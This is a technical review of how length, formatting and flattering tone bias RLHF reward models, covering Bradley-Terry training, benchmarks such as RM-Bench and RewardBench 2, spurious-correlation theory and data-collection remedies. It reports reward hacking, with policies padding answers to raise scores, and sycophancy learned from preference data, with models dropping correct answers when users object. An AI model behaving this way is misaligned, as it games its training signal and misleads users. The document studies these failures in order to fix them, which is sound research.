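# Keeping length, formatting and tone out of reward models: data design and statistical adjustment

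## Preference data, reward models and the attributes that mislead them

A reward model is a language model adapted to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number that scores the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of chat assistants train a reward model on records of which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The score is used in place of human judgement because people could not read every answer the assistant writes during training.

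Reward models favour surface features such as length, headings, bullet points and a flattering tone, even when the content is no better, or is wrong. Training on their scores pushes assistants towards long, heavily formatted, agreeable prose. Researchers have proposed remedies for every stage of the process, from choosing annotators to adjusting the finished scores arithmetically. These remedies differ widely in the resources they require and in how well they work once an assistant is trained to maximize the score.

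### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, used three datasets that cover much of the range of label sources. In WebGPT (19,600 pairs), human annotators compared long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange data (100,000 pairs), upvotes on the question site determined the labels. In RLCD (40,000 pairs), a language model wrote both answers and was instructed, for example, to make one of them unhelpful. The label came from that instruction rather than from a comparison of the answers.

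To turn labels into scores, developers usually rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that people prefer A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to the same prompt changes nothing, and a score of 4.5 means nothing on its own.

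Training consists of adjusting the reward model's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training program lowers its average over all pairs. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points the cost falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points the cost is 2.13. The formula has no term for the reason behind a label. Whatever helps to predict the label lowers the loss, whether that is a correct fact or a bulleted list.

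### Optimising a policy against the score

The policy is the language model that developers train to produce high-scoring answers. In RLHF the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left unchecked, this process can carry the policy far from ordinary language, into regions where the reward model has seen no data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

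r(x, y) − λ · D_KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the model from which training started. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The KL penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. When Singhal and colleagues tripled λ from 0.04 to 0.12, the average answer on WebGPT shrank from 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 120. But simulated judges preferred the shorter answers to those of the standard policy only 45% of the time, and on the other two datasets length hardly changed.

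Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Because only the ranking matters, even a tiny bias toward a surface feature can determine which answer is selected when the scores are otherwise close.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rests on an identity. If a policy maximises the KL-penalised objective exactly, one can read the reward back from its probabilities:

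r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The constant β has the same role as λ, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z(x), because both answers in a pair share a prompt. This leaves a loss on the policy's own probabilities, so one can train the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy still contains an implicit reward, which comes from the same labels and reflects any imbalance in them.

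### Nuisance attributes and reward hacking

A nuisance attribute is a surface property of an answer, such as length, formatting or tone, that the reward should ignore when quality is equal. Quality means what the reward should track, usually correctness and usefulness.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. A correct one-sentence answer, explaining that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. An answer that wrongly named quantum entanglement instead and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics scored 4.66. Without the added clause, the wrong answer scored 4.47, so the factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points and the clause raised it by 0.19.

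Best-of-n sampling over these answers would pick the wrong one. Over many such cases, a policy trained with reinforcement learning would learn to pad its answers. Raising the reward score without raising quality is called reward hacking. It can happen without any intent by the policy, as long as the score responds to something easier to increase than quality.

Deciding when an attribute such as length or formatting is a nuisance is partly a matter of judgement. Longer answers are often longer because they contain more, and readers may have good reasons to like a list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with human judges on five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The reward models favoured the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and people favoured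 it about as often, so a method that removed every preference for structure would depart from what these readers wanted. But for jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

### A mild imbalance, amplified

Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was chosen in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in the Stack Exchange data and 63.1% in RLCD. Always picking the longer answer would therefore do better than random guessing, but not by much.

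The reward models trained on these pairs relied on length far more visibly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the strongest correlation even though its data had the weakest imbalance. Policies trained with these reward models also gave longer answers. On WebGPT, PPO increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and a reward based only on length reproduced most of the apparent gains.

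These are small models from 2023, and the comparison needs some care because a correlation doesn't measure how much reward rises with length. A reward model that had learned only a slight preference for length, and nothing else, would show a perfect correlation while predicting the 56% quite accurately. The high correlations may therefore reflect how little else the models had learned as much as an exaggerated preference for length. The distinction doesn't matter for best-of-n, which selects the longest answer in either case.

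The test by Bharadwaj and colleagues is cleaner, because people and models judged the same pairs. The researchers began with Skywork, a widely used open collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers had list formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of one attribute, with the rest meant to stay the same, and showed the results to human judges and to four reward models trained on Skywork. Averaged over the five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The human results come from 100 pairs per attribute, with three judgements each. The judges were not the people behind the Skywork labels, so differences of taste may explain some of the gap, though they would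 have to be large to explain all of it.

### RM-Bench and its three splits

Testing whether a remedy works requires pairs of answers in which style and correctness vary independently. RM-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, provides such pairs for about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model cannot succeed just by favouring the stronger model's answers. For chat, Liu and colleagues inserted factual errors into correct answers. For code and mathematics, they sampled answers until one passed an automatic check and another failed.

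Each answer then exists in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o stripped out the markup to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. In chat the correct answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in the three styles. Crossing three styles of right answer with three styles of wrong answer gives nine pairings, which fall into three splits:

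| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal pairs, and the plainer style in Hard pairs. The score on each split is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model rates the correct answer higher, and guessing would give 50%.

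A reward model that judged only content would score the same on all three, while one that only counted words would score close to 100 on Easy and close to 0 on Hard. A high Easy score with a low Hard score therefore shows that style strongly influences the model's judgments, and a Hard score below 50 means that style outweighs correctness more often than not. The average can hide this. In the 2024 results, one reward model built on Qwen2 7B scored 90.7 on Easy and 34.5 on Hard, while the chat model SOLAR 10.7B, tested through its implicit reward, scored 57.5 and 69.4, yet their averages were 64.9 and 64.8. SOLAR was also biased, but towards plain answers.

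Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best RM-Bench average in 2024, scoring 89.0 on Easy, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) found the same pattern in a newer model. In *Patterning in Practice*, they trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork pairs, without any correction, and it scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4. These scores are typical of ordinary training, but better ones are possible. The same paper reports that the most robust reward models on RM-Bench are ones that another group trained on 26 million curated pairs.

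RM-Bench has two weaknesses. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the correct ones 351, so even the Normal split contains a slight length cue. There is also limited evidence that its scores predict how policies behave. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained on them using PPO, and found a correlation of 0.55 between benchmark scores and downstream task performance, which was not statistically significant at conventional levels.

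### RewardBench, and the signals inside its successor

Papers on debiasing usually report a second kind of test to show that the remedy has not damaged the reward model's general judgement. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) established the format in *RewardBench*, a collection of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each paired with a chosen and a rejected answer. The benchmark soon became less useful. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among top models a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results after RLHF.

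*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench with 1,865 prompts in six subsets: Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math, Safety, Focus and Ties. In every subset except Ties, where each question has many correct answers, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The scores were only a rough guide to PPO results, because reasonably good reward models mostly led to similar policies and some high-scoring ones led to poor policies. Those high-scoring models had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy had started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a separate fine-tune of the same Llama base model.

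This benchmark for reward models itself contains surface cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model examine answers without their labels and propose surface patterns as small executable tests, such as whether an answer exceeds 300 words. They kept the patterns that correlated with an answer being chosen or rejected both in one part of the data and in a held-out part.

In Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, 163 patterns survived. Answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected, and answers with more than three bullet points had 6.1 times the odds. The long answers were rejected 82% of the time, compared with 75% for all answers in Focus and, as these figures imply, only about 42% for shorter ones. In Factuality, by contrast, answers with Markdown headers had 2.8 times the odds of being chosen. In Math, a stock phrase about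 solving the problem step by step was a sign of a correct answer, and in Ties, longer answers tended to be wrong. None of the 95 candidate patterns in Precise Instruction Following survived. The strongest signals were apologies and refusals in Safety, but these are hardly spurious, since answers in that subset are meant to refuse.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns. This matters because, in their work on other text classifiers, several patterns with strong statistical links to a label had no effect on the classifier's decisions. Still, a reward model that merely penalised long answers could gain points on Focus even if it could not assess relevance. A better RewardBench 2 score after a length correction is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless one looks at the subsets separately.

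### Where one can intervene

A developer who wants to keep a nuisance attribute out of the reward can act at five points:

- at collection, by controlling which answers people compare, who compares them and what question they answer;
- at the selection of pairs, by dropping, matching or weighting those already in hand;
- by adding constructed pairs, such as rewritten answers that differ in one attribute, or equally good answers with a random label;
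- during training, by giving the reward model a separate way to account for the attribute;
- on the finished scores, by estimating how much of each score the attribute explains and removing that part.

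## How a nuisance attribute gets into the learned reward

A reward model can learn to score long answers higher because the annotators preferred them. It can also learn this when the annotators ignored length, if length correlates with something they valued and is easier for the model to detect. The two cases need different remedies, but the preference pairs alone are often not enough to distinguish them.

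### Two features and two equations

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study a model simple enough to solve by hand. They describe every answer by a list of numbers, called features, some measuring quality and the rest measuring nuisance attributes, and they compute the score as a weighted sum. Since only score differences matter, a preference pair contributes just the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. With one feature of each kind, call the difference in quality Δc and the difference in the attribute Δs. Training looks for the weight on quality, θc, and the weight on the attribute, θs, that minimise the average over all pairs of

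−log σ(β(θc Δc + θs Δs)).

The same algebra applies to ordinary reward models and DPO. An ordinary reward model has β = 1. In DPO, β is the constant from the implicit reward, and the weights measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Two summaries of the data determine the final weights. The vector μ contains the average differences, μc and μs. A positive μs means that chosen answers have more of the attribute, on average, than rejected ones. The second-moment matrix Σ contains the averages of Δc² (Σcc), Δs² (Σss) and Δc times Δs (Σcs). If the better answer in a pair usually has more of the attribute, Σcs is positive.

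For small score differences σ(t) is close to the straight line 1/2 + t/4, with an error below 0.02 for t between −1 and 1. Moya and colleagues substitute the line for the curve, and the gradient of the average loss becomes

−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ.

The weights start at zero, where only μ matters, so an attribute with a positive μs gains weight from the very first step. As the weights grow, the term with Σ grows too, and training settles when the two terms cancel:

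Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Take β = 1, Σcc = Σss = 1, Σcs = 0.5, μc = 0.4 and μs = 0.3. The equations are

θc + 0.5 θs = 0.8
0.5 θc + θs = 0.6

and the solution is θc = 0.667 and θs = 0.267. One extra unit of the attribute raises the score 40% as much as one extra unit of quality.

### Mean bias and leakage

Solving the two equations for the attribute's weight gives

θs = (2/β) · (Σcc μs − Σcs μc) / (Σcc Σss − Σcs²).

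Moya and colleagues read this as the sum of two channels. Mean bias is the part that contains μs. Correlation leakage is the part that contains Σcs and μc, and it operates even when μs is zero. Here are both channels for three values of μs, with everything else in the example unchanged:

| μs | Mean bias | Leakage | Weight on the attribute | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.800 | −0.533 | 0.267 | 0.667 |
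| 0.2 | 0.533 | −0.533 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.533 | −0.533 | 1.067 |

For a given lead on the attribute among chosen answers, the attribute's correlation with quality lowers its learned weight, whereas "leakage" suggests that some of the weight meant for quality spills over onto the attribute. Better answers tend to have more of the attribute, and chosen answers are better by 0.4 on average, so they would be expected to lead on the attribute by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 even if nobody cared about it. If they lead by 0.3, that is more than quality accounts for, and the attribute gets a positive weight. If they have no lead, then among equally good answers the one with less of the attribute must be winning more often, so the model learns to penalise the attribute.

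So a reward model can still learn something about length from a dataset in which chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its method, which adds reversed pairs until the mean difference in style is zero. This leaves the correlation in place, and the method relies on keeping the policy close to its starting point to limit its effect.

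### More data of the same kind

The equation Σθ = (2/β)μ describes a model fitted to unlimited data. With a finite sample, the weights scatter around that solution, and extra pairs from the same source reduce the scatter. In the example with μs = 0.3, those extra pairs bring the attribute's weight closer to 0.267, not to zero.

Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best possible model on new data. The bound has an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, apart from a small contribution from regularisation, while the shift term doesn't depend on n. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the main part of the estimation term but leaves the shift term unchanged, which is why the paper calls the error irreducible.

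Having weight on the attribute does no harm until the attribute's relation to preferences changes. If the average difference in quality stays the same, the average log-likelihood changes by about

(β/2) · θs · (new μs − old μs).

Suppose the better answers in new data have less of the attribute than the worse ones, so μs goes from 0.3 to −0.3. The log-likelihood drops by 0.08, and the average lead of the better answer over the worse one falls from 0.347 to 0.187. If μs drops to zero instead, the attribute stops helping on average but still adds noise to every comparison.

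Optimising a policy against the reward itself causes this kind of shift, because the policy writes more of whatever raises the score. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues called the result reward misidentification, meaning that a learned reward does well on held-out comparisons but produces poor behaviour once a policy optimises it.

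"Irreducible" here means only that more data from the same source won't help. Collecting or constructing pairs differently changes μ and Σ. Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equally good answers with random labels, which works by changing Σ.

### Annotators who judge only quality

Moya and colleagues' central theorem is that if μs or Σcs differs from zero, the attribute's weight is "generically" nonzero. In the table row with μs = 0.2, both quantities are positive, yet the weight is exactly zero. This exception is consistent with the theorem because "generically" means outside a set of cases with measure zero, just as a dart thrown at random will almost never land exactly on a given line.

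The trouble is that 0.2 is no accident. Suppose the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight w on quality and no weight on the attribute. For a pair in arbitrary order, the probability that they prefer the first answer is about 1/2 + wΔc/4. Averaging over all pairs then gives

μc = (w/2)Σcc and μs = (w/2)Σcs.

With w = 0.8 these come to 0.4 and 0.2, and the fitted weights are 0.8 and 0. When annotators judge only quality, the data fall on the line whatever the correlation between quality and the attribute. The result also holds without the straight-line approximation. Minimising the full loss on unlimited data recovers the annotators' weights, including any that are zero, if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model has full information about quality, and no feature is a perfect copy of another.

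The paper assumes something close to this. Its invariance assumption is that preferences stay the same when the attribute changes and quality does not, so it sets the true weight on the attribute to zero. Under that assumption, with Bradley-Terry labels and fully visible quality, ordinary fitting gives the right answer. In *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) write that the problem arises even without any mistaken preference labels and with infinite data. This claims more than the theorem supports, because the problem can arise in that case only if a further condition holds.

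The annotators may actually like the attribute. If they hold exactly the weights 0.667 and 0.267, the reward model would recover those weights and be right about its annotators. A reader's comment under the post by Thornley and colleagues describes an extreme case where labels follow how good an answer looks at a quick glance. If appearance and real quality correlate at 0.8, putting all the weight on appearance predicts the labels best.

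Another cause is that the model captures quality poorly. Suppose the annotators care only about quality, with w = 1.2, and the model's input is a noisy measurement of quality in which two thirds of the variance is real quality and one third is noise. In the linear approximation, this gives exactly the same values as the original example, Σcc = Σss = 1, Σcs = 0.5, μc = 0.4 and μs = 0.3, so the fitted weights are again 0.667 and 0.267. The attribute gets weight because it carries information about quality that the noisy measurement has lost. This may well be the common case for real reward models, which can count bullet points far more reliably than check a proof.

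Selecting pairs by their outcome can also introduce a nuisance attribute into the learned reward. For example, a developer might keep only the pairs on which a second judge agrees with the annotator. If that judge favors long answers, this removes some of the pairs that the shorter answer won. If μs rises from 0.2 to 0.3 as a result and the other averages stay the same, the weight on length goes from zero to 0.267. Selecting pairs by their features, for instance by showing annotators mostly pairs with a large difference in length, leaves the labels' dependence on quality intact.

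Training that stops early has a similar effect. If the linear equations are followed step by step with μs = 0.2, the attribute's weight rises to 0.154, when the weight on quality is only 0.49, and then falls back towards zero. A model whose training stops at that point keeps the attribute's weight. A penalty on large weights also leaves some weight on the attribute. Such a penalty enters the equations as an addition to Σcc and Σss, and adding 0.5 to each gives weights of 0.5 on quality and 0.1 on the attribute. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) works out, for ordinary linear regression, how reliance on a spurious feature depends on regularisation, the strength of the correlation and how simple the feature is.

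### What the simulations contain

The experiments by Moya and colleagues do produce attribute weights, so their data must differ from the benign case somewhere. The appendix shows where the data differ for most of the experiments.

In the main linear simulation, the labels depend on the full difference between the answers, including the attribute. Of three further linear set-ups, one has an annotator who uses both quality and the attribute. Another has no annotator and draws the differences from a distribution with a nonzero mean and an arbitrary covariance, so the result may not match any annotator who judges only quality. These two set-ups confirm the formula, but they don't test whether clean labels lead to a biased reward.

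In the remaining set-up, the features are correlated and the annotator uses quality alone. During training, the attribute's weight rises above the value the formula predicts, then drifts down, but it is still too high after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues explain the remaining gap by score differences that have grown too large for the linear approximation. Incomplete training may also contribute, since the linear equations predict this rise and fall when labels depend only on quality.

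The results of a simulation meant to demonstrate the shift term are harder to reconcile with its listed settings. In those settings, the labels depend only on quality, and the attribute correlates with quality at 0.75. A model that had recovered the annotators' weights would be just as accurate after the attribute's sign flipped, yet accuracy settles just below chance however many pairs the model trains on. The fit caps the overall size of the weights, which can move some weight onto a correlated attribute. In a simple linear model of this kind, that would lower accuracy but not below chance, so the listed settings probably omit something that matters.

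The explanation is clearer with neural networks. The simulation hides true quality from the network. Ten features each equal quality plus noise, and the noise varies as much as quality does. A shortcut feature is much more strongly linked to quality, with noise of only 0.15. The network receives a random mixture of all these features. When the relation between shortcut and quality reversed, accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. More pairs could not help, because the shortcut was the better guide to quality in all of them.

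In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, chose between two hotels. Only price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better and how the pair was labeled. Lobby size, building age, number of employees and other irrelevant details tracked the hotels' true value with a strength of 0.99. After DPO training on 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer tracked value, and 64% when they favored the worse hotel. The model learned to rely on these details even though the labels were clean, because it has to work out value from a description and the guest's needs but can read the lobby size directly, and the training set contains hardly any pairs in which the two disagree.

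A last simulation, of a small linear reward model, covers the extreme case. In every training comparison where the attribute varies, one genuine quality feature varies with it by the same amount. No amount of such data could separate their effects, and gradient descent from zero would give them equal weights. The theorem excludes this case because it requires Σ to be invertible.

### Overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the problem as one of causal inference. The question they ask is what an annotator would prefer if one changed a single property of an answer and left everything else alone. Annotators label only the pairs in front of them, so the answer has to come from comparing pairs that differ in many ways at once. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which that works:

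- the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to that pair;
- nothing unrecorded influences both which pairs an annotator sees and which answers they prefer;
- a limited set of features captures everything about the prompt and the answers that affects the preference;
- every combination of those features has some chance of occurring.

These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, but most of them are hard to meet with ordinary preference data. For example, users of a chat assistant write their own prompts, so medical experts ask about specialised topics and receive answers full of jargon, and they may also like jargon more than other people do. A model with no information about who is asking can then learn to reward jargon for everyone. Leaving out a feature that matters also distorts the estimates, because the model attributes part of its effect to features that correlate with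 it.

The last condition on the list, overlap, matters most for nuisance attributes. (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call it latent positivity, and use "overlap" for the version that must hold within each group of users.) To learn that length is irrelevant, a reward model needs long and short answers at every level of quality. In real data, some combinations like these are rare. Complete answers usually require some elaboration, so few are also succinct. Similarly, work-related prompts seldom get an informal reply.

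To measure the effect, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following and used it to label pairs of answers. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two ratings correlated, and trained the reward models on only the text and the labels.

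| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the ratings conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even without any correlation, so the effect of correlation is the change down each column. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.9 lowered scores by 1.7 points on similar pairs and 6.7 points on conflicting ones. An evaluation on data like the training data would have missed most of this drop. In UltraFeedback as published, the correlation between these ratings is 0.63.

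The reason is that only conflicting pairs show how much each feature counts. If one answer is both more truthful and better at following instructions, it wins under any positive weights. When the differences in the two features are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at ρ = 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Both ratings in this experiment count towards the reward, so neither is a nuisance, but the same arithmetic applies when one of the true weights is zero.

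Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem, which unlimited data would solve as long as the correlation is not perfect. Moya and colleagues describe a different failure, which more data does not fix. When labels are clean and the model can detect quality accurately, enough data will recover the correct weights, but weak overlap increases the number of pairs needed. In a linear model, the number needed for a given precision grows as 1/(1 − ρ²), so a correlation ρ of 0.9 requires about five times as many pairs as no correlation, and 0.99 requires about fifty times as many. If annotators like the attribute, or the model cannot detect quality accurately, the fitted weights converge on a solution that gives the attribute weight, and extra pairs only make that solution more precise.

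A second experiment removed overlap altogether. It used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged answers to one set of prompts for helpfulness and answers to another set for harmlessness. An earlier group had added synthetic labels for the opposite goal to each set. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the annotator's goal matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always, and gave the reward models the goal but not the prompt type as input. They then tested the models on mismatched goals and prompts, such as judging helpfulness on prompts written to provoke harm.

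A plain reward model scored 60.0% on mismatched pairs when goal and prompt type were unrelated in training, 55.9% when they matched nine times in ten, and 54.9% when they always matched. A model with a separate output for each goal, trained so that its internal representation would not reveal the goal, scored 63.7%, 58.9% and 53.5%. This second model did at least three points better than the plain one when training included some mismatched examples, but slightly worse when it included none. On matched pairs it led by four to six points in all three cases, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would have missed the problem.

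### Bystander, carrier, or something people want

Whether one should remove an attribute from the reward depends on why it predicts preferences.

The attribute may correlate with quality without influencing readers' preferences. If the stronger of two models writes better answers and also uses more headings, headings will predict the labels although no reader cares about them. The invariance assumption of Moya and colleagues describes this case, and removing the attribute's influence on the reward is justified. However, if the reward model measures quality badly, the attribute was supplying real information, and removing it will lower accuracy on pairs like the training pairs. In return, the reward remains reliable when the correlation no longer holds.

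Length may rise because quality rises. A proof with all its steps is longer than one with gaps, and readers want the steps. A method that removes everything length predicts will therefore overcorrect and penalise complete proofs. One can justify removing only the effect of length with the content held fixed, which is the reward for padding. That effect is hard to estimate because complete but succinct answers are scarce.

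Or people may want the attribute for its own sake. Readers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked structured answers, and for such readers a preference for structure is not an error. There is then no statistical reason to remove the attribute's effect from the reward. A developer may still have other reasons, for instance that flattery pleases users but serves them badly, but removing it on those grounds is a decision about what the reward should track. Moya and colleagues blur the distinction between what people prefer and what the reward should track. They write that a spurious feature may influence annotators and is spurious because it should not govern the policy, yet their invariance assumption is that it does not influence preferences at all.

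One attribute can have all of these roles in the same dataset, and the balance can change with the prompt, since some prompts call for long answers. Averages and correlations will not show the mix of roles, because the weights 0.667 and 0.267 fit annotators who like the attribute exactly as well as they fit annotators who care only about quality that the model measures badly. Separating the two requires changing the attribute while keeping the content fixed, then checking whether the annotators' preferences change. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs of answers generated to differ in one feature and asking annotators to explain their choices.

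## Restricting what is collected: answers, annotators and questions

Before collecting labels, a developer chooses which answers to pair, who compares them and what to ask. The choice of answers determines how much an attribute such as length varies and how closely it tracks quality. The choice of annotators and their instructions determines how much the annotators' own taste for the attribute affects the labels. A well-chosen question can also recover some information about why an annotator preferred one answer.

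### Which two answers meet

Datasets often pair answers from different models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 10,681 prompts, each with two rated answers from different sources. The sources included several generations of NVIDIA models, Mixtral and human writers. Mixing sources makes differences in quality common, but stylistic features typical of the better model will also tend to correlate with quality.

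The extreme case is delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen answer, a weak model writes every rejected one, and nobody judges the pair. Write p_C(y) and p_R(y) for the probabilities that the two models produce answer y. Given answers A and B, one from each model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is the chosen one:

p_C(A) p_R(B) / [p_C(A) p_R(B) + p_C(B) p_R(A)] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(y) = log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)].

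This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward that best fits the labels detects which model wrote the answer. It gives weight to every habit that distinguishes the two models, including unwanted ones.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced one such habit, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, to preference data. They put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to models that answered all of them correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training data, switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. About half of its 260,000 preference pairs came from delta learning, which pairs a preferred answer from a strong model, here Qwen3-32B, with a rejected answer from a weak one, here Qwen3-0.6B. The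 strong model switched 22.5 times as often as the weak one. After DPO on those pairs alone, the switching rate was 35%. With the labels reversed, it was 0.6%.

A reviewer reading the pairs would have found almost nothing to flag. Users corrected a factual error in only 11 conversations in the dataset. A language-model judge rated 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

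Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers were usually more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect the difference in size. The practical advice is to pair models with similar rates, or to let a judge choose from a large pool. GPT-4.1 had picked from a pool of 23 models for most of OLMo 3's other pairs, and training on those pairs alone had less than half the effect of the full dataset. All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured sycophancy in only this way.

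Taking both answers from one model removes the differences between models, but that model's answers still differ from one another. In the *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, one NVIDIA model wrote all the answers, and rated verbosity still correlated with rated helpfulness at 0.26. Using a single model therefore doesn't guarantee that helpfulness ratings are independent of verbosity. The correlation was only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which drew answers from many sources, but this isn't evidence for mixing sources, because the average answer also tripled in length and the annotation procedure changed between the two datasets.

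A stricter rule fixes the attribute itself, for example by requiring both answers to be 150 to 200 words long or to use only plain paragraphs. An editor could instead correct one fact in an answer and pair the original with the corrected version. Edits need checking, because even a small change in content can alter length, as the errors inserted into RM-Bench's chat answers did.

If the rule holds exactly, Δs is zero in every pair, so μs, Σss and Σcs are zero too. The training equation for the attribute becomes 0 = 0, and any weight on the attribute fits equally well. The annotators' preference for length cannot affect the labels, but the labels also contain no evidence that length is irrelevant. In the linear model, the weight stays at its starting value of zero. A real reward model, however, starts from a language model that already represents length and formatting, and the score it attaches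 to them is a by-product of pretraining and regularisation. That score goes unnoticed until a policy starts writing 600-word answers.

A band that narrows the differences in an attribute without removing them does not by itself lower the fitted weight on that attribute. Suppose annotators who like the attribute put a weight of 0.667 on quality and 0.267 on the attribute, and the band shrinks every difference in the attribute to a tenth. The annotators like each extra word as much as before, so with unlimited data the fitted weight is still 0.267. The band does make regularisation more effective. Adding 0.01 to Σcc and Σss leaves the weight at 0.267 in the original data but halves it to 0.133 in the banded data. If the annotators are indifferent to length, the band has no benefit, and establishing that indifference with the same precision takes about a hundred times as many pairs.

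### What annotators are told

Instructions are meant to limit the influence of annotators' taste. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. They instructed annotators that verbosity should mostly not affect the ranking, except to break ties. The exception undercuts the rule, because a nuisance attribute should make no difference when two answers are equally good.

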